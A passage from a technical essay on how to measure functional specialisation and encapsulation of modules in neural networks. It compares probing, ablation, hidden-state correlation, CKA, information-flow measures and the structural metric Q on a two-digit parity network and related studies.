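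A lesion also changes activity in regions connected to the damaged one. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On Imputing Function to Structure from the Behavioural Effects of Brain Lesions*, simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the cortex and the thalamus, and tracked the resulting loss of activity in other regions. Every conventional way of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. A region can look essential to a task because the region that performs the task depends on its input.

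Young and colleagues also described a case where lesions were informative. They studied a simple network that reproduces an effect seen in animals, in which one lesion removes the ability to turn towards a stimulus and a second lesion restores it. They could work out what each part of the network contributed by combining the effects of lesions with knowledge of the connections, which are always available for a trained network.

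### What artificial networks change

Artificial networks avoid several problems with double dissociation in patients. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, review objections to the method, including that the evidence is not experimental and that patients partly regain lost functions. With a frozen network, the experimenter chooses the lesions and the weights cannot change to recover a lost function, although other components may still compensate immediately (self-repair). The experimenter can also restore module 0 before blanking module 1, so both lesions affect the same network and there is no need to assume that two patients started out alike.

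The experimenter also knows exactly where each lesion is. Most neuropsychologists dropped Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places, because they were more interested in the mind than the brain. Davies argues that evidence about location can still strengthen the case for separate components.

A double dissociation supports a more direct claim when the modules are marked in advance, as in the two-digit network. Neuropsychologists use it to infer components they cannot see, whereas Béna and Goodman already have two modules and can blank either one completely. If the readout still identifies the second digit without module 0, it does not need module 0 for that digit, at least on those images and with that replacement for the missing activity. This is close to what separate modifiability means, so it requires very little inference. The reading network would fail the same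 test, because removing the whole direct pathway would cut the letters off from meaning and stop the network from reading either kind of word.

But redundancy can hide a module's role in a task. Even perfect control over lesions doesn't reveal what a component does, as a study of a microprocessor shows.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the results can be compared with a known answer. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped some games but not others,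 and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game.

By the usual reasoning, the chip contains some transistors specific to *Donkey Kong* and others specific to *Space Invaders*. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because each transistor helps perform a simple operation, such as adding two bits, that one game happens to need at the start and another does not. The result would probably not carry over to a fourth game. Differences in difficulty cannot explain the dissociation, and neither can noise, recovery or a biased choice of patients, because the simulation is deterministic and the experiment covered every transistor.

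The mistake is to treat a whole game as one of the chip's functions. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Testing each digit separately, instead of only the answer to the parity task, follows the same principle, but the experimenters still chose digit recognition as the function to test. One way to check that choice is to give the frozen network a new readout for a related judgement, such as whether each digit is greater than 4. If module 0 recognises the first digit, blanking that module should ruin this judgement for the first digit but not for the second.

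## Irrelevant-input dependence: whether a module reacts to what does not concern it

Probing and ablation both rely on a readout trained to identify digits, so their results depend partly on that training. Béna and Goodman's third measure, which they use to test domain specificity, requires no readout or lesion. It compares a module's hidden states on different inputs to find which input changes alter them. If module 0 processes only the first digit, changing the second digit should leave its state almost the same. The amount the state does change is the module's irrelevant-input dependence.

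### Correlating hidden states

As for probing, the experimenter records the hidden states of module 0 for many pairs of images, at a chosen time step. The next step is to take two examples with the same first digit, such as 3 and 8 in one and 3 and 5 in the other, and correlate the two hidden states across the module's units. For states h and h′, the Pearson correlation is

r(h, h′) = Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(h′ᵢ − h̄′) / √[Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ (h′ᵢ − h̄′)²]

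where i runs over the 25 units and h̄ is the average activation of all the units in state h. The result is 1 if the two patterns of activity match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. The link between module m and digit k is the mean correlation:

M(m, k) = mean of r(h, h′) over all pairs of examples that share digit k

The base value b is the same mean correlation taken over all pairs of examples, whatever their digits. If a module ignored the second digit, fixing that digit would not make the module's states any more alike, so the mean correlation would be about b.

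Suppose that the states of module 0 have a mean correlation of 0.82 when the first digit is fixed and 0.46 when the second is fixed, and that b is 0.40. The corrected links are

(0.82 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.70 and (0.46 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.10

so F⁰ = 0.60, and the module responds mainly to the first digit. In 2021 Béna and Goodman put the raw correlations into their ratio score with no base value, which would give this module only 0.28.

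For probing, b is 0.1 for every module, but here it depends on the module's own activity. It therefore makes sense to measure b separately for each module, and it no longer cancels out in comparisons between modules. The large number of pairs can also make the results look more precise than they are. A thousand examples make 499,500 pairs, but each example appears in 999 of them, so the margin of error should come from resampling the examples or, better, from training several networks.

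The same approach works for other inputs with two separable properties. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applied it to vision models, using the content and artistic style of a picture instead of two digits. The paper compared two subspaces, sets of directions in activation space that can run across many units, rather than groups of units. Pictures with the same style had more similar states in the style subspace than in the content subspace, and pictures with the same content showed the reverse. Unlike the modules of the two-digit network, these subspaces had been trained to bring such pictures together, so some separation was to be expected, though Saha and colleagues did test it on new pictures.

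### What distorts the correlations

Handwriting, rather than the second digit, may explain most of why the link of 0.70 falls short of 1. Two people's 3s produce somewhat different states, so even a module that received only the first image would have a mean correlation below 1. Averaging over pairs of examples that share both digits but not the images gives the ceiling on this correlation. If the ceiling is 0.85, letting the second digit vary lowers the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82. Putting the ceiling c in place of 1 gives (M − b)/(c − b), which raises the two links to 0.93 and 0.13 and F⁰ to 0.80.

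A more direct test is to keep the first image the same and change only the second. Without added noise, a frozen network always gives the same response to the same input, so any correlation below 1 must come from the second image. In a network with separate images, the correlation at the first time step must be exactly 1 because no signal from the other module has arrived yet, which makes it a convenient check on the code.

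Sensitivity to handwriting also helps show whether a module has reduced its image to a digit. A module that only scrambles the image, as in the random network that did well in probing, would have noticeably different states for two differently written 3s, so its uncorrected link would probably be weaker than that of a module that had extracted the digit. Correcting for the ceiling removes much of this difference, so the ceiling itself is worth reporting, along with the same figures for an untrained network.

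Activity that is common to all inputs raises every correlation, because the Pearson formula subtracts the average over the units within one state but not each unit's own average over inputs. If half the units stay near 0.9 and half near −0.9 whatever the digits, and the digits move them by only about 0.1, any two states will have a correlation of about 0.99. A base value b close to 1 is a sign of this problem. Subtracting b corrects for most of the inflation, but dividing by 1 − b, here about 0.012, turns an error of 0.003 in a mean correlation into an error of 0.25 in the link. Subtracting each unit's average over all inputs before computing any correlations fixes this by bringing b close to 0.

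Even then, a few units whose activations vary widely can outweigh all the others. Suppose that 23 units follow the first digit, each with a variance of 0.01, and that the other two switch between −1 and 1, in opposite directions, according to the parity of the second digit. These two units account for 2 of the total variance of 2.23. The correlation is then about 0.10 with the first digit fixed and 0.90 with the second fixed, so the module appears to specialize in the second digit although 23 of its 25 units follow the first. One can detect this by checking whether the score changes sharply when the most variable units are left out. Dividing each unit's activation by its standard deviation gives all units equal weight and changes F⁰ from −0.79 to 0.84. It also magnifies units that barely respond to anything, so it is best to exclude those first.

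The first figure describes where most of the module's activity goes, and the second describes what most of its units do, so neither is simply the right one. If they disagree this much, the module needs closer examination.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because fixing one digit then partly fixes the other. If the second digit copies the first digit half of the time and is random otherwise, two examples with the same second digit share their first digit 32.5% of the time, compared with 10% for independent digits. An ideal specialist in the first digit has identical states when that digit is the same and uncorrelated states when it is not. When the second digit is fixed, the specialist's mean correlation is 0.325. Its base value is 0.10, which gives it a link of 0.25 to a digit that it ignores completely. Béna and Goodman's 2021 task had a mild form of this fault because it left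 out some pairs of digits, so two examples with the same second digit shared their first digit one time in eight.

This fault is easy to detect from the data alone, by counting how often the other digit also matches. The usual fix is to draw the test digits independently, even if the network trained on correlated ones. If that would test the network on combinations it has hardly seen, one can instead use only pairs of examples whose first digits differ, and check whether sharing the second digit makes their states more alike.

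The Pearson correlation also misses some changes, because it stays at 1 if every unit's activation rises by the same amount or is scaled up by the same factor. A module that encoded the parity of the second digit as a small, equal rise in all its units' activations would appear not to react to that digit. The average squared distance between states would reveal the rise, and calculating it from the same recordings takes little compute.

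### Why plain correlation is enough

Researchers who compare hidden states often use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing different layers, or networks trained from different random starting weights. In such comparisons, the fifth unit of one network has no particular counterpart in the other. If two modules are identical except that their first two units are swapped, a state of (0.9, −0.9, 0) in one becomes (−0.9, 0.9, 0) in the other. The correlation between these states is −1, although the modules do the same thing.

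CKA gets round this by comparing examples instead of units. For each network, one first works out how similar the states are for every pair of examples, and then how well the two sets of similarities agree. Let X and Y contain the activations of the two networks on the same examples, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The simplest version is

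CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It does not change if one reorders the units, rotates the activation space or multiplies all the activations by a constant. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately did not extend this to every reversible linear transformation. They proved that a measure with that property cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many units as there are examples, and it would also ignore which directions in activation space vary most.

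Béna and Goodman consider plain correlation sufficient because they compare each module only with itself, so its units already match from one input to the next. This seems right. They also attribute the advantage of CKA to the non-linearity of neural networks, but Kornblith and colleagues argue for it mainly on the basis of which transformations a measure should ignore. In most of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the linear and non-linear versions of CKA gave similar results.

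One could still use CKA on a single module by recording its states for a list of image pairs, replacing all the second images and comparing the two sets of states. A module that ignored the second image would score 1. This would correct for activity common to all inputs, but not for highly variable units, because linear CKA depends on how much the activity in both sets varies along each direction, as *System identification of neural systems* (2023) points out. CKA is more useful for testing whether module 0 and module 1 represent the digits in the same way, which plain correlation can't do.

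### Variance by task and by factor

A mean correlation describes a whole module, so it can hide differences between the units. Fractional task variance gives a value for each unit. Saha and colleagues trace it to a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues of networks trained on many cognitive tasks. One first measures how much a unit's activity varies across the inputs of each task. If these variances are V(A) for task A and V(B) for task B, the fractional task variance is

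[V(A) − V(B)] / [V(A) + V(B)]

It is 1 for a unit that varies only during task A, −1 for a unit that varies only during task B, and 0 for a unit that varies equally in both.

The two-digit network has only one task, but one can treat changes in the first image as A and changes in the second as B, keeping the other image fixed each time. A unit with a variance of 0.09 for A and 0.01 for B would then have a value of 0.8. A unit with variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 would have the same value, so units with very low variance need to be excluded here too.

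The main advantage is being able to plot the values of all the units, as *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* does for pairs of tasks. If half the units in a module respond only to the first digit and half only to the second, the plot has a peak at each end. If every unit responds equally to both digits, the plot has a single peak in the middle. F⁰ could be 0 in both cases.

However, the result depends on how the signals are distributed across individual units. Suppose one unit carries a signal s about the first digit and another carries an equally strong signal t about the second. Their values on this measure are 1 and −1. If the two units carried (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2 instead, together they would carry the same information, but both values would be 0. Such mixing has little effect on correlations between the states of a module with many units.

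One can also divide a unit's variance among all the things that affect it. Take a unit with these average activations for two possible values of each digit:

| | Second digit 4 | Second digit 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First digit 7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first digit moves the unit's average activation 0.4 above or below the overall average of 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.4², or 0.16. The second digit moves it by 0.1, a variance of 0.01. Adding these two effects predicts activations of 0.7, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.3, each of which is wrong by 0.1. These errors add a variance of 0.01, called the interaction because it depends on the combination of digits. If handwriting contributes a variance of 0.02, the total is 0.20. The first digit then accounts for 80% of the variance in the unit's activation, the second digit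 for 5%, the interaction for 5% and handwriting for 10%.

We can also use these shares to interpret the correlations. If every unit in a module had the same shares, and we subtracted each unit's average, the mean correlation would be about 0.80 with the first digit fixed, 0.05 with the second fixed and 0.90 with both fixed. The last figure is the handwriting ceiling. It is higher than the sum of the other two because it includes the interaction.

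The interaction is important for the parity rule. A unit might be active only when the two digits have the same parity. For any value of one digit, half of the possible values of the other match its parity, so knowing only one digit does not help predict the unit's activity. All the variance that the digits cause is interaction. Béna and Goodman's measure would show no link between this unit and either digit, even though the unit depends on both and comparing parities is part of the task. Changing one image while keeping the other the same would expose the dependence.

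The variance can also be divided by time. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* measures each unit's variance separately for each period of a task, such as when the network receives a stimulus or has to remember it. For the two-digit network, measuring the variance at every time step would show when a module starts to react to the other digit.

### A response is not evidence of use

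All these measures record what a module reacts to, but the rest of the network may not use the reaction. Béna and Goodman acknowledge the general problem with a comparison from Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, that one learns little about what moves a car by watching its speedometer. Variance and correlation depend on the size of a response and don't account for the weights that come after it. A unit in module 0 may vary widely with the second digit but have outgoing weights close to zero. In another unit, a change of only 0.05, multiplied by a weight of 20, would move a readout score by one point.

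In tanh networks trained on several tasks, Saha and colleagues found that 30% of units were specialised for one of two tasks, as measured by their variance, but removing units chosen this way produced no double dissociation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* sensibly reports lesions to groups of neurons alongside its variance measurements.

The objection has less force against the first half of the criterion. Domain specificity requires that a module respond only to certain inputs, and its responses are the right evidence for that. Domain specificity also requires that the module operate only on those inputs, which correlations cannot establish.

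In two-digit networks with separate outputs, the second digit is partly relevant to module 0, whose task depends on that digit's parity. An ideal module 0 would therefore react when the second digit changes from 4 to 7 but not when it changes from 4 to 8. A score averaged over all changes mixes these two cases and depends on how strongly the module's units respond to parity, which is one reason it can differ from the probing score. It is better to report the changes that preserve parity separately, since only those are irrelevant to the module's task.

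If the module reacts to such changes, a version of counterfactual ablation can show whether the reaction has any effect. The experimenter runs the network on a 3 and a 4, then on the same image of the 3 with an 8, and copies module 0's final state from the second run into the first. The two states differ only because of the second image. If the readout's scores stay the same over many swaps, the readout does not use the reaction. Copying the states at earlier time steps as well tests whether module 1 uses it.

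## Limited access to information: measuring what leaks between modules

Fodor considered encapsulation, which limits the information a module can access while it is working, perhaps the most important feature of a module. None of Béna and Goodman's three measures tests it directly. Probing shows what information a module's state contains, ablation shows what the network loses without the module, and hidden-state correlation shows which inputs the module reacts to. Module 0 might receive the second digit, use it and overwrite it by the next step, and a probe of its final state would then miss it. And if both modules receive both images, module 0 might contain the second digit without having received any signal from module 1.

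Information that a probe can read from a network can have little effect on the network's performance. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to predict the closing brackets in strings such as ([{}]). In these networks, each position draws on earlier positions through attention links. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read how deeply nested a bracket was (the correlation with the true depth was about 0.67), yet deleting the directions that encoded depth did not harm performance. Blocking the single link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Other tests suggested that the networks do use depth to determine where to attend, so the deletion result does not establish that depth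 information is unused.

### How much traffic the parity rule allows

If each module has its own output, a network that follows the parity rule can't be completely encapsulated, because at least one module needs some information about the other digit. To measure leakage, we first have to work out how much information must pass between modules for the network to do the task.

In the ideal one-bit solution, the parity bit gives each module a corrected link of 0.11 to the other's digit, so F can be at most 0.89. This limit follows from the rules of the task; Béna and Goodman do not report it. It assumes that each module has its own image, that the digits are independent and equally common, and that each module recognises its own digit perfectly and receives only the parity of the other. Any accuracy above 0.2 on the other module's digit is then leakage. In the worked example with an F of 0.65,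 probes read the other module's digit with accuracies of 0.28 and 0.37. Of the 0.35 difference between that score and 1, the permitted parity bits account for 0.11, leakage for 0.14, and imperfect recognition of each module's own digit for 0.10.

The ceiling depends on the design, however, because parity doesn't have to pass in both directions. Suppose module 1 always gives its own digit a score of 1, while module 0 gives its digit a score of 2 if the parities match and 0 if they differ. The right answer then always gets the larger score, even though module 1 receives nothing from module 0.

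With a shared readout, the modules don't need to communicate. The readout can give each possible answer 1.5 points if it is the first digit, 1 point if it is the second digit, and 1 point if it has the same parity as the second digit. For the digits 0 and 3, the answer 3 gets 2 points and 0 gets 1.5. For 4 and 8, the answer 4 gets 2.5 and 8 gets 2. Each of these points depends on only one digit, so a linear readout can add them up from two modules that don't communicate.

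| Design, with separate images | Parity bits needed | Highest possible F |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs, both modules receive parity | One each way | 0.89 |
| Separate outputs, only module 0 receives parity | One, to module 0 | 0.94 |
| Shared readout | None | 1 |

This may partly explain why Béna and Goodman find more specialisation with a shared readout, which they attribute to a coordinating effect.

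Training may also fail to find the efficient solution, in which the modules exchange parity. With separate outputs and the sparsest communication, Béna and Goodman's networks of 25-unit modules were right only about 60% of the time. A network that ignored parity could do as well by always reporting the second digit under the rule and the first digit under its mirror image. The sparsest networks are therefore probably highly specialised more because their modules are isolated than because they exchange parity efficiently.

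An accuracy of 0.2 doesn't establish that the module received parity, either. A module that received only whether the second digit was below 5 would give the same accuracy. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed a suitable check in *Conditional probing*. It measures what a network's state adds to a baseline. They used it to find what a language model's state reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. For the two-digit network, the baseline would be the true parity of the second digit. A probe given only this baseline scores 0.2, and adding the state of a module that contains only parity doesn't change the score. If the module instead contains only whether the digit is below 5, the two bits together sort the digits into four groups, and the score rises to 0.4.

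### Specialisation over time

Béna and Goodman come closest to measuring leakage when they compute each module's specialisation score, Fᵐ, at every time step in networks with 1, 10 or 100 active connections between the modules. In these experiments each module has its own image and the readout is shared, so in principle the task requires no communication between modules.

When the images did not change, specialisation in densely connected networks fell only once, when communication began. Béna and Goodman suggest this is because the images are fully available at every step, so there is little new to send after the first exchange.

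To test this explanation, they added fresh noise to the input at every step. According to the supplement, this noise was the average of a few other images from the same training batch, multiplied by a noise level. With the noise added, specialisation in highly connected networks kept falling, especially at the higher of two noise levels. This supports the explanation, but noise also makes the digits harder to recognise, which could lower the scores by itself.

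The experiment in which the digits appeared at random times is the most informative about encapsulation. Both inputs began as pure noise, and the modules could communicate throughout. Neither module specialised before a digit appeared. When the first digit appeared, both modules began to specialise on it, although module 1's input was still noise. When the second digit appeared, each module first specialised on its own digit, and then specialisation declined. With more connections, the module still receiving noise specialised on the other module's digit faster, and the later decline was also faster.

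An idle module's score is an unusually clean measure of leakage. Module 1's own input contains nothing about the first digit, so any information a probe finds there about that digit must have come through the connections. When both digits are present, the score is ambiguous. A fall in Fᵐ could mean that the module has gained information about the other digit or lost information about its own, and only the separate links show which.

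Encapsulation can therefore change within a single run. At the first step, before any signal has passed between modules, every network with separate images is perfectly encapsulated, however densely it is wired.

### How much information the messages contain

A more direct approach is to measure the signals themselves. Let D be the second digit, P its parity, and m all the signals that module 0 receives from module 1 during a run. The leakage in bits is the conditional mutual information

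I(D; m | P) = H(D | P) − H(D | m, P)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the digit. The result is 0 if the signals reveal only parity and log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, if they identify the digit. For signals that revealed whether the digit was below 5, it would be 0.97 bits.

*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) uses conditional mutual information to define the flow of a particular message through a network. It conditions on other signals because two connections can together reveal a message even when neither reveals anything about it alone. This happens when one carries a random bit and the other carries a bit indicating whether the message matches it.

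Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues applied this definition to trained networks in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021). They call conditional mutual information "notoriously difficult" to estimate, and they studied only binary variables. They trained a classifier to predict the variable from the activations, then used Fano's inequality to convert its error rate into a lower bound on the information.

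For digits, the bound from Fano's inequality is far too loose. A probe that recovers only a digit's parity has an accuracy of 0.2, which guarantees just 0.06 bits of information, although parity carries 1 bit. The probabilities that the probe assigns give a better estimate. If it assigns 0.2 to each of the five digits with the correct parity, its average log loss is 2.32 bits per digit, which is 1 bit less than the 3.32 bits for a uniform guess over all ten. Estimating conditional information still requires subtracting one imperfect estimate from another, so a small positive result may be an estimation error.

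Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether information flow predicts the effect of removing a connection. In networks with three hidden units, removing connections with larger flows tended to have larger effects. But in a network with five hidden layers trained on digit images, the relationship was weak and inconsistent. They also give two counterexamples that apply to any measure of this kind: an informative unit whose outgoing weights are zero, and a signal that contains no information about the message but controls whether the message gets through. Module 1 could influence module 0 in this second way without passing on any information about its own digit.

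Conditional mutual information can also miss dependence between modules that share images. If module 0 receives the second image itself, the signals from module 1 can add no information beyond that image, so the mutual information conditional on the image is zero. Yet module 0 might depend heavily on those signals, because module 1 has already done the computation needed to recognise the digit. Detecting this dependence requires conditioning on what a probe of limited power can extract from module 0's own state, as Hewitt and colleagues' method does.

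The mutual information between the two modules' states can be measured without making these choices, but it can be low because one module holds little information. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks of 40 units to remember two independent bits while minimising the information shared by the two halves. An index of how far each half followed its own bit averaged 0.623, compared with 0.072 without the added goal. But in 10 of 20 runs the weights between units did not form clear modules. In a typical failure, one half did the whole task while the other produced little but noise, so the halves shared little information.

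Zero would also be the wrong target for the parity task. If each module has its own digit and the parity of the other's digit, both states contain both parities, so they share 2 bits.

### Blocking and swapping messages

Intervening on the messages avoids most of the estimation problems and tests whether module 0 uses what it receives. The simplest intervention sets all signals from module 1 to zero. This has the same fault as zero ablation, because module 0 may have learned to rely on a constant signal that carries no information.

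Swapping messages is better because it uses signals that have actually occurred. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The experimenter reruns the network with the same image of the 3 but a 9 in place of the 5, records what module 0 receives at every step, and replays those signals in the original run. This changes the digit behind the message but not its parity, so module 0's scores should stay the same if it uses only parity. If they change, it is using something more, though possibly just the other writer's handwriting. The experimenter can check for this by replaying signals from a different image of a 5. Signals from a run with a 4 should lower module 0's scores, because the parities no longer match. If they don't, module 0 may not use the message at all, and an unchanged result with the 9 is weak evidence that it uses only parity.

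Replaying a complete recording also prevents feedback from complicating the result, because a change in module 0 can't alter what module 1 sends back at the next step.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, use a similar method on teams of language models. One model has a broad view of a task and sends a short message to another, which must act on a limited view. With one pair of models, messages raised accuracy on a coding benchmark from 0.633 to 0.775 but lowered it on a tool-use benchmark from 0.889 to 0.653. Xie and colleagues also stored a message and replayed it to different receivers, so any difference in their behavior had to come from the receivers. Some recovered the right content but still chose the wrong action. The same could happen in module 0, so it makes sense to measure the change in its hidden state as well as in its output.

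An intervention that blocks one route can miss information that arrives by another. Sharma and colleagues repeated their experiment with sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Blocking the link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth had presumably learned another route. In the two-digit network, this problem arises mainly with shared images. Large language models have far more possible routes. To trace them, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) works backwards from an attention head to the earlier signals whose removal would stop it attending to a particular word.

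Even if swapping has no effect, the module may not be encapsulated in Fodor's sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines by what a system can access. A module may still have access to a signal that has no effect on it for any tested input, just as people have access to filing cabinets they never open.

### Limiting the connections

Showing that a module cannot access information requires a limit on the channel. The easiest quantity to calculate is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) calls isolation:

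isolation = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

Here W_int is the total size of the weights inside the module, and W_ext is the total size of those that enter or leave it. If all the weights in the two-digit network were the same size, isolation would be 1/(1 + 2p), which is 0.997, 0.969 and 0.758 for 25-unit modules with 1, 10 and 100 connections each way.

Isolation is useful for comparing wirings, but it doesn't limit information, since even one connection could transmit the whole digit. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier methods for training teams of agents, which compressed continuous messages without an explicit limit on bandwidth. Its solution includes quantisation, which restricts messages to a fixed set of values.

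With quantised signals, one can calculate a firm upper limit. If c connections each carry one of k values on T occasions, they can transmit at most

c · T · log₂ k bits

In a run of five steps, signals from module 1 can reach module 0 four times, so even a single connection restricted to two values could send 16 different messages, more than enough to identify one of ten digits. To enforce the one-bit solution, the experimenter would have to restrict the connection to two values and allow it to transmit only once. That guarantees encapsulation up to one bit, but only for the new network. Quantising the signals of a network that has already been trained is itself an intervention and may break the network.

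Neuroscientists often describe a channel by its number of dimensions instead. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) explains the method, which predicts one region's activity from another's using a linear map of limited rank. The rank is the number of independent patterns the map can pass on. If a map of rank 1 predicts module 0's next state from module 1's current state as well as a full map does, the modules appear to communicate along one dimension. One dimension can still carry many bits, and shared images can make each module's activity predictable from the other's even with no connections between them.

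Counting or cutting connections between modules also depends on drawing the boundary between them in the right place. Saha and colleagues point out that even when units have mixed responses, modules could still exist as subspaces, "simply rotated off the coordinate axes". Two such modules can share units, so no set of connections separates them. One would have to find the subspaces first, then block the influence of one on the other.

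## How the measures compare on the same networks

The two-digit network has modules with a known boundary, so an experimenter can apply several measures to the same two groups of units and check whether the results agree. Béna and Goodman did this while varying the number of connections between the modules. Probing, ablation and hidden-state correlation gave similarly shaped curves. This agreement is encouraging, but the wiring makes some of it almost inevitable, and it is easy to construct networks on which the three measures disagree.

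### From wiring to Q

Béna and Goodman plotted specialisation against structural modularity, Q. For a network with M connections in total,

Q = (1/M) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of units in the same module. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if unit i sends a connection to unit j and 0 if it does not. Pᵢⱼ is the chance of that connection in a randomly rewired network in which every unit keeps its number of outgoing and incoming connections. It equals the number that i sends times the number that j receives, divided by M.

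For two equal modules of n units, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Each module has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run in each direction between the modules, so M = 2n²(1 + p).
2. Each unit sends and receives about n(1 + p) connections, so Pᵢⱼ = n²(1 + p)²/M = (1 + p)/2.
3. There are 2n² pairs within modules, all of them connected, and each contributes 1 − (1 + p)/2 = (1 − p)/2 to the sum.
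4. Dividing the sum by M gives Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which is another way of writing 1/(1 + p) − 1/2.

For modules of 25 units, this gives:

| Connections each way | p | Share of connections inside modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 99.8% | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 98.4% | 0.484 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 86.2% | 0.362 |
| 625 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

A Q above 0.4 usually counts as very modular, but the share of connections that stay inside modules at a given Q depends on the number of modules. For g equal modules, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g. A Q of 0.4 means that 90% of connections stay inside a module when there are two equal modules, but only 50% when there are ten. Q also depends on what fraction of the possible connections exist, not on how many there are. A Q of 0.49 allows about six connections each way between modules of 25 units, but about 100 between modules of 100 units, and those 100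 could carry far more information. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity, and they did not systematically try others.

### Three curves with the same shape

In networks with separate images and separate outputs, all three specialisation scores were still low when Q had passed 0.4, which for these modules means fewer than about 70 connections between them in each direction. The scores rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

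The sharpness comes partly from the scale. Going from 100 connections to 10 raises Q by 0.122, but going from 10 to 1 raises it by only 0.014, so if specialisation rose by the same amount each time, the second stretch of the curve would look almost nine times as steep. Béna and Goodman also plotted the scores against p on a logarithmic axis and found the relationship clearer. The most important finding is that a network can keep 90% of its connections inside its modules and still show little division of labour, which is true whichever axis is used.

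The 2021 version of the study used modules of 100 units and a slightly different set of measures. Specialisation measured by probing through a bottleneck, or by correlation, rose only above a Q of 0.49, while specialisation measured with weight masks rose from a Q of about 0.4. These Q values look close, but they correspond to about 100 and about 1,100 connections each way, respectively. Béna and Goodman wrote that the measures "qualitatively agree", and all three did rise as connections became scarce, but an elevenfold difference in where the rise begins is large. The 2025 comparison no longer included weight masks, the measure that had differed most from the others.

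The measures will inevitably agree to some extent when each module has its own image. If the experimenter removed every connection between the modules, module 0 would contain no information about the second digit. A probe for that digit would perform at chance, masking the module would not affect performance on it, and changing the second image would not change the module's state. All three measures would link module 0 more strongly to its own digit, even in an untrained network. Agreement in sparsely connected networks is therefore a useful check that the measures respond to the absence of information, but it does not show that they identify the same learned division of labour.

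Two measures can also agree on average but disagree about individual networks. A constructed example has two networks at each of three levels of connectivity. At the densest level, one network scores 0.15 on the first measure and 0.05 on the second, and the other scores 0.05 and 0.15. The scores at the middle level are 0.35 and 0.25 for one network and 0.25 and 0.35 for the other. At the sparsest level they are 0.85 and 0.75 for one and 0.75 and 0.85 for the other. The two measures have the same average at every level, and their correlation over all six networks is 0.94, but they rank the two networks at each level in opposite order. One could test for this by comparing the measures across networks with identical wiring but different random starting weights. Béna and Goodman released the data behind their figures, which should make the comparison fairly easy.

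The results reported after this experiment come mainly from probing, so whether ablation and correlation would have given the same answers for other architectures is largely untested.

### Agreement between close relatives

Some later studies compared measures on other networks, but the measures were often closely related. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) identified the weights that mattered most for each of several rules, first by removing weights and then by estimating, from the slope of the output, how much each removal would change it. Under both methods, the selected weights preserved performance on their own rule better than on others. This supports using the estimate when removing every weight would take too much computation, but the estimate approximates the first method, so the two are not independent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture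 Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same modular pattern with zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, though counterfactual ablation did the most damage.

Changing how one scores the damage can make more difference. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied a language model whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. They picked six families of 16 experts that seemed to serve particular languages or skills, and removed each family in turn. A family counted as a module if removing it damaged its own language or skill at least three times as much as any other, and more than removing random sets of 16 experts did.

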